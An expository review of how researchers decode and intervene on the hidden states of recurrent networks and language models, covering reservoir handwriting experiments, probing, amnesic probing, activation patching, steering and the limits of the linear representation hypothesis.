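The 98.7% shows that the frozen network can sort a new recording into one of ten learned categories and maintain that category while it writes. It doesn't show that the network kept the sound itself. During recurrent training, all recordings of a digit had the same target trajectory for the writing period, and the recordings from one speaker shared a listening target stretched to fit each word's length, so the targets already grouped the recordings. Training also pulled the trajectories for different recordings of a digit closer together, which probably removed some of the sound's detail.

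### Disturbances and changes of speed

For the remaining tests, Goudar and Buonomano used a network of 2,100 units and one speaker. They disturbed the network with 25-millisecond pulses, either halfway through the spoken word or a tenth of the way through the writing. In one example, a strong pulse pushed the pen off course in the middle of a "three", but the pen returned to its course before the digit was complete. Accuracy fell gradually as the pulses grew stronger. The network was less affected by pulses during listening, because the sound kept pulling it back towards the right trajectory.

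To test the effect of speed, they trained a network on one recording of each digit at 0.7, 1 and 1.4 times its original duration, then tested it at durations from half to double the original. The fully trained network generalised well beyond its training range. The network trained only for writing did very well within that range but worse outside it.

Goudar and Buonomano found that for slower speech, the network's state moved more slowly and took a longer path, roughly parallel to the original. Because the paths stay apart, a suitable readout could probably recover the speaking speed as well as the digit. The pen task doesn't test this, because its target drawing is the same at every speed.

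### What the reviewers questioned

eLife published the reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. The reviewers' main complaint was that the biological lesson was unclear. Machine-learning researchers had already shown that recurrent networks can turn one sequence into another, so success at the task was by itself little evidence about brains.

The reviewers also asked whether the mechanism depended on the unusual training method. Goudar and Buonomano responded by training another network with backpropagation, which adjusted all the weights together using only the error in the pen's output. This network performed less well, but it similarly handled changes of speed with parallel paths. This is the most useful addition from the review because it shows that the parallel paths do not require a separate target for every unit.

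Another question was whether a network trained at a single speed would generalise to others. In reply, Goudar and Buonomano cited the network trained only for writing, with no training on the listening period. They argued that recurrent networks inherently tolerate some variation in speed and that training at several speeds improves this tolerance. That is plausible, but it only partly answers the question, as they acknowledge. A reviewer also noticed that the writing-only network was almost perfect at intermediate speeds and wondered whether the training for listening was redundant. It does not seem to be, since omitting it reduced the score in the test across speakers from 98.7% to 71%.

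The most important point for memory concerned the 300-millisecond pause. A reviewer suspected that the network could not wait for a signal before starting to write, and Goudar and Buonomano agreed that it does not adapt well to a variable delay. They suggested training it to settle into a steady state until the signal comes. As it stands, the network retains the digit as part of a sequence that runs on a fixed schedule, so it can't hold the digit for an arbitrary length of time.

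After a second round of review, the editors asked for a more candid account of the limitations. The published discussion states that the learning rule is biologically implausible because it needs an explicit target for each recurrent unit.

### When the network can see its own pen

In both experiments, the network wrote without receiving the pen's position. Many handwriting models receive it, so their drawings are much weaker evidence of memory, because the ink already on the page can supply information the network would otherwise have to retain.

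Charbonneau and Shouno (2018), in *Neural Trajectory Analysis of Recurrent Neural Network in Handwriting Synthesis*, studied a trained network with three layers of 400 LSTM units. At each step, the network receives the current pen state and part of the text to be written, and predicts the next pen state. If it first receives a sample of someone's handwriting, it continues in that person's style. Charbonneau and Shouno recorded 120 runs, using three texts and either a sample from one of four writers or no sample. They reduced each layer's activity to a few dimensions.

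The trajectories differed more between styles than within a style, most clearly in the second layer. Within a style, different letters produced different movements of the state, especially in the first and third layers. Charbonneau and Shouno conclude that the network represents styles as separate subspaces and letters as dynamics within them. The differences between styles are convincing, but they do not establish that the network retains the sample without help from its input. Each stroke it produces is already in the borrowed style and becomes input at the next step, so this feedback could partly sustain the style.

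Fagan and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models*, trained models to imitate handwriting recorded on a tablet. Their model contains a random reservoir with fixed weights, but trained networks process the reservoir's input and output, so this is not a linear readout. The model receives the current pen position and, when it has to draw several characters, a picture of the one to draw. The table gives the Fréchet distance between the drawing and the original, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other, with neither turning back.

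| Model | S | C | L | Several characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reservoir with trained input and output networks | 2.39 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 4.19 |
| Plain echo state network | 4.08 | 3.28 | 1.73 | 10.52 |
| Feedforward network without a reservoir | 3.70 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 4.62 |

The feedforward network has no memory, yet it comes close to the best model on several characters. The pen's position and the picture are evidently enough to determine most of the next movement. The plain echo state network did badly there and often failed to reach the end of a character, but it also lacked the trained network that processes the picture. Its score of 10.52 is therefore weak evidence of how much its reservoir retained.

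*Scene-Adaptive Readout and Decoding in Diffusion Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a task similar to the pen task, predicting a car's path. It freezes a trained driving model and trains a separate decoder for each layer to turn its hidden states into future positions of the car. This test is more informative than drawing a single curve because the path depends on the scene. But the decoder also receives a draft of the path from the model's own output, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the hidden states alone.

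To show that a network had retained a curve, and not just a label that selects one, an experiment would have to give the network the curve itself as input. The readout would then have to redraw curves it was not trained on. *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery with Diffusion Models* (2026) sets a similar task, recovering the order and path of the strokes from a picture of a finished character, but it trains a whole model rather than a readout of frozen states.

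### Whether brains have enough dimensions

Drawing an arbitrary curve with a linear readout requires states that vary in many independent directions. If the state moves along a straight line at constant speed, x(t) = p + tq, then the pen's horizontal position is a·p + t(a·q), where a is the vector of horizontal readout weights. The vertical position has the same form, so the pen can only draw a straight line, whatever the weights are. More generally, a trajectory confined to a few dimensions gives the readout only a few independent signals to combine.

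Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020), in *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, found that recorded brain activity looks more like this than like a random reservoir. They analysed recordings from monkeys in four experiments, during periods of at least a second in which nothing around the animal changed. They counted how many dimensions the activity had covered up to each moment. The number rose for about half a second and then nearly levelled off, whereas in a simulation of Laje and Buonomano's stabilised network it kept rising steadily.

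The recordings differed from the simulated network in two further tests. In the tasks where Cueva and colleagues could decode elapsed time from the recordings, most of the information came from neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they subtracted this linear trend from each neuron's activity, decoding dropped almost to chance in the recordings but remained accurate in the simulated network. They also trained linear classifiers at one moment and tested them at others. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted whether the monkey would get a reward remained nearly perfect at other times. In the simulated network, a classifier that identified which of the two patterns was under way fell to chance.

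In this last result, the simulated network retains which pattern it is producing, but the direction that encodes it keeps changing. A researcher who fitted a readout at one moment and tested it at another would wrongly conclude that the network had lost this information. The pen readout avoids this mistake because it is fitted to all moments of the drawing.

The evidence against random reservoirs as models of the brain is strong for the tasks that Cueva and colleagues studied. It is weaker for handwriting, because the monkeys were mostly waiting and probably made no reproducible movements. Cueva and colleagues mention that researchers have found high-dimensional sequences in the hippocampus and striatum of rodents, and suggest that such activity might appear only when a task requires movement. They also note that a brain could use a nonlinear decoder to produce complex outputs from low-dimensional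 activity. Recordings from an animal while it draws or writes would be a fairer comparison.

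## Whether the network uses what the decoder can read

In the pen experiments, the linear readout moves the pen, so whatever it recovers from the hidden state affects what the system does. A trained language model has its own output layer, and a decoder that a researcher adds is not connected to it. That decoder may recover the tense of a sentence perfectly even if the model would have produced the same next word without that information.

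The question can come up in a reservoir too, if a researcher adds a second readout just to measure memory. With linear readouts, simple arithmetic answers it. Let the system's output be w·h, where h is the state, and let the added decoder read a·h. Removing everything that h holds along the direction a gives

h′ = h − (a·h / a·a) a

and changes the output by −(a·h)(a·w)/(a·a). If a and w are at right angles, this is zero, as it is for the older inputs in the delay line whose output reads only the first unit.

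In a language model, many nonlinear layers may separate the state from the output, and no such formula exists. Researchers have to alter the state, run the rest of the frozen network and see what changes. They can remove a direction from the state, shift the state along that direction (steering), or replace the state with one from another run (activation patching).

### Properties that training did not need

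Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained identical encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained a small nonlinear probe on the frozen encoders to recover each property.

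| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

These figures are for an LSTM with averaged states, and guessing would give 50%. The automatic tense labels matched the benchmark's only 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably included some present-tense sentences, but that can hardly explain why the scores are so close.

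Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When encoders trained on the full data started from random word vectors instead, the tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But some properties get into the state without pretrained vectors. Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which the encoder had to compare the first letters of two strings, and they inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still identify the strings that contained it with accuracy well above chance. We would expect this from work on reservoirs, since a recurrent state carries traces of its input unless something removes them, and training puts little pressure on the network to remove a harmless one. Smaller encoders, which had less spare capacity, retained less information about the inserted letter.

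Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, but this is true only if the probe could have found the information. For example, the GRUs that stored symbols by magnitude used information that ordinary probes almost entirely missed.

### Making BERT forget

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its states and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last-layer states, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this on the remaining states until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most frequent class. BERT's output layer then predicted words from the reduced states. As a control, they removed the same number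 of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
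| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Word accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this version BERT's input included the word it had to predict. BERT's states have 768 components, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. The result for grammatical relations is therefore weak evidence, and the 12-class result is much more convincing.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the output layer does not need. However, when Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, accuracy fell somewhat. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to build its later states.

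In the masked version, removing the 12 part-of-speech classes lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Most of the loss was on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. They tested only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each, so there could still be a moderate relationship. But the result is enough to show that a high probe score is not sufficient grounds for inferring that the network uses a property.

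### Damage to other information

Removing hundreds of directions is bound to destroy other information along with the property in question. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction per class, computed from the difference between that class's average state and the average of the rest. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the states as little as possible. The table gives word accuracy for the part-of-speech property, which has 45 classes.

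| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the repeat of the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the large drop was not evidence that the model used part of speech. The same happened with grammatical relations. The precise methods gave smaller drops but much better evidence, because removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. These results also suggest that most of the original fall from 94% to 12% came from damage to other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output stage, which raised accuracy to about 97%. The model had therefore lost the part of speech, or something that the labels could replace.

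Even a precise method removes only linearly decodable information, and only from the states it is applied to. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes of later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently rebuilt the property from the information that remained.

Swapping whole states avoids the need to find a direction. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced the state at "Germany" with the same model's state at "France". Such swaps produced the intended answer, in this example "Paris", in a median of 55% of cases. Each success shows that the model uses something in that state to choose its answer, but not which part. The failures are harder to interpret, because later positions may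 already contain information about Germany from lower layers.

### States that no input would produce

An intervention can also put the network in a state it never normally enters. For example, if all natural states lie within a distance r of some centre, one natural state might be r to the right of the centre and another r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a state about 1.41r from the centre, outside the natural range.

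*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and shows that three common methods shift the states of real models in a similar way. The shift is often harmless because later layers are insensitive to it. But an unnatural state might change the output exactly as the researcher predicted by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

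In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted pathways in four language models that let interventions do so, to test whether these successes can be distinguished from genuine ones. Without an intervention, the pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the model had to choose between "he" and "she", and Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find the best directions to swap. For the three types of pathway that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathways. Checking whether the altered state looked natural didn't help in this task, because the successes that relied on planted pathways were closer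 to natural states than the genuine ones.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the check misses nearly all wrong-mechanism successes in which each unit stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual units behaved abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a subject–verb agreement task also looked suspicious when Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions from the search.

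Researchers can also answer the objection by comparing interventions that disturb the network equally. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering states at one token position strongly affected a model's stated confidence, while similar disturbances at the next position had a markedly different effect. General disruption can't explain that contrast, though a hidden pathway at the first position still could. Another approach is to keep the altered states closer to natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along the curve where natural states lie instead of in a straight line. Grant and colleagues reduced the drift with an extra training penalty and lost no accuracy. Liu and Chen's own penalty, applied in GPT-2 to the layers after the intervention, cut the share of "he" or "she"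 successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

### Geometric relations in frozen language models

A linear probe can also easily decode information that a model's own answers do not reflect. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, listing lines, circles and their coordinates. A linear probe classified the relation between two elements as one of eight options, such as "parallel", "tangent" and "no constraint". Each model was also given a line of the form "Constraint(E1,E2) =" to complete, and the option whose first token scored highest counted as its answer. The measure is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the eight classes. Guessing would give about 0.125.

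| Model | Probe, random weights | Probe, trained weights | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.516 | 0.709 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.521 | 0.725 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.546 | 0.714 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.531 | 0.716 | 0.141 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.509 | 0.716 | 0.129 |

(The random-weight scores come from a different test sample, but the trained probes scored almost the same on both.)

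As a control, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.56 to 0.60 lower, so the original probes weren't just fitting arbitrary labels. A linear decoder of the raw coordinates scored 0.372, but a nonlinear one built from decision trees scored 0.697, so the relations were already in the input and the trained models made them easier to decode linearly. Training made little difference for a second target, whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or just enough. Probes for that target scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on random ones.

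The models' own answers were poor partly because of a bias towards certain labels. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this bias raised the scores of the eight models to between 0.142 and 0.380, still at least 0.345 below the probes. This comparison somewhat favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled pairs while the models got none. Liang and colleagues therefore gave the probes and the models the same 400 examples. Lightly fine-tuned versions of three models then scored 0.637 to 0.699, slightly above probes on the frozen models (0.611 to 0.627) and well above decision trees trained on the input (at most 0.484). Fine-tuning may have changed the states as well as how the model uses them, so it is unclear how much of the relation was already available to the output layer.

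Liang and colleagues tried to steer the answer from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the difference between the average states of the two classes, but this failed. At the greatest strength, it worked in 0% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 8.2% for random directions. They also had some success at repairing corrupted inputs by restoring the original states, but this repaired the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the relation. The audit as a whole shows convincingly that a decodable relation may not affect the answer. It doesn't rule out that the models sometimes use the relation, for example when they continue a drawing.

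Steering can also work where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, by adding the average difference between states with and without worked examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the model's own output layer could not decode the answer from the unsteered state at any layer. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of those ten. Decoding worked but steering failed in only three combinations. Because a steering vector adds information, its success shows that the model can respond to the vector, but it does not show that the unsteered state already contained the answer.

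### What reaches the output

The logits, which are the scores the output layer gives every token before the softmax, come between a hidden state and a one-word answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of coloured shapes to three models that process images and text, and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained linear probes on the hidden states and on the highest logits. The table gives results for LLaVA-7B, where L is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 in these models.

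| Property | Baseline | Best hidden state | 2 logits | 2L logits | 15L logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 12% | 81% | 14% | 79% | 81% |
| Shape | 33% | 100% | 34% | 96% | 100% |
| Material | 50% | 80% | 52% | 71% | 74% |
| Size | 50% | 85% | 55% | 77% | 83% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

The two logits for "yes" and "no" hold little beyond what affects the answer, such as whether noise has degraded the picture. A few dozen more logits contain most of the information about the object that can be decoded from the hidden state, including properties that the question doesn't mention. Decoding information about the rest of the scene takes more logits, and a smaller share of it can be recovered.

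The logits inevitably carry some information about the final state, because they are weighted sums of its components. With as many independent logits as the state has components, one could solve for the state exactly. But a probe can work with surprisingly few. When only the top 20 logits were visible for each answer, as some commercial services allow, a probe still identified LLaVA's colours 56% of the time.

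The colour affects the scores of many tokens but doesn't decide between "yes" and "no", so whether the model "uses" it depends on which outputs we consider. This hardly matters for privacy, because an outsider who can see the logits can recover the colour either way.

### One direction, four tasks

John Hewitt, who co-wrote the paper on control tasks, has produced counterexamples to two assumptions about the directions that probes and steering methods find. The first is that moving further along a direction gives more of the same feature, and the second is that adding two directions combines their features. Many researchers make these assumptions when they treat such a direction as the network's own unit of meaning.

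Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task is writing with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steer the model towards their own task but whose sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task.

A later layer with thresholds makes this possible. Suppose one unit outputs z − 1 when the push z exceeds 1, a second unit outputs z − 2 when z exceeds 2, and each outputs zero otherwise. Let the first task's score be the first unit's output minus twice the second's, and let the second task's score be the second unit's output alone. A push of 1.5 gives scores of 0.5 and 0, while a push of 3 gives 0 and 1. A linear decoder would show only that z had doubled.

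One objection is that vectors found by optimisation are unnatural. Hewitt replies that differences between average states are odd too, and invites critics to define naturalness precisely. The objection has some force, because optimised searches readily exploited the pathways that Liu and Chen planted. But in their standard interventions on unmodified models, individual units rarely showed abnormal activity, even when the interventions used optimised directions.

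Hewitt's result is an existence proof, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that linear probes work well. His vectors therefore do not cast doubt on a readout that recovers a past input. However, a good probe or successful steering at one strength is not enough to conclude that a direction has the same meaning in the network wherever it appears and at any strength. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, found a related mismatch in Gemma-2-2B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits states into candidate features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in a steering vector at most 0.4% of the time. This mismatch could also mean that the autoencoder's features are the wrong ones.

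### When a claim needs an intervention

A recall test with random inputs is a causal experiment because the researcher sets the input. The claim that the network retained the input therefore needs no further intervention. Claims about how much of its input a reservoir retains, or how easily a linear decoder can read a state, don't need one either.

In ordinary text, the researcher does not set each property independently, so a decoder may be reading something that occurs alongside the target instead of the target itself. Comparisons with decoders trained on an untrained copy of the network, or on the input alone, help with this problem. Altering the hidden state is still unnecessary if the claim is only about what the state contains.

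Testing a claim about how a network's state affects its output requires altering that state. Examples are the claims that a model produced "are" because its state marked the subject as plural, or that it would answer differently without some piece of information. A swap or a precise removal can support such a claim if suitable controls have little effect. It is harder to show that a network does not use a property, because one would have to remove the property, including any nonlinear traces, from every layer and position where the network could use it, while leaving everything else intact.
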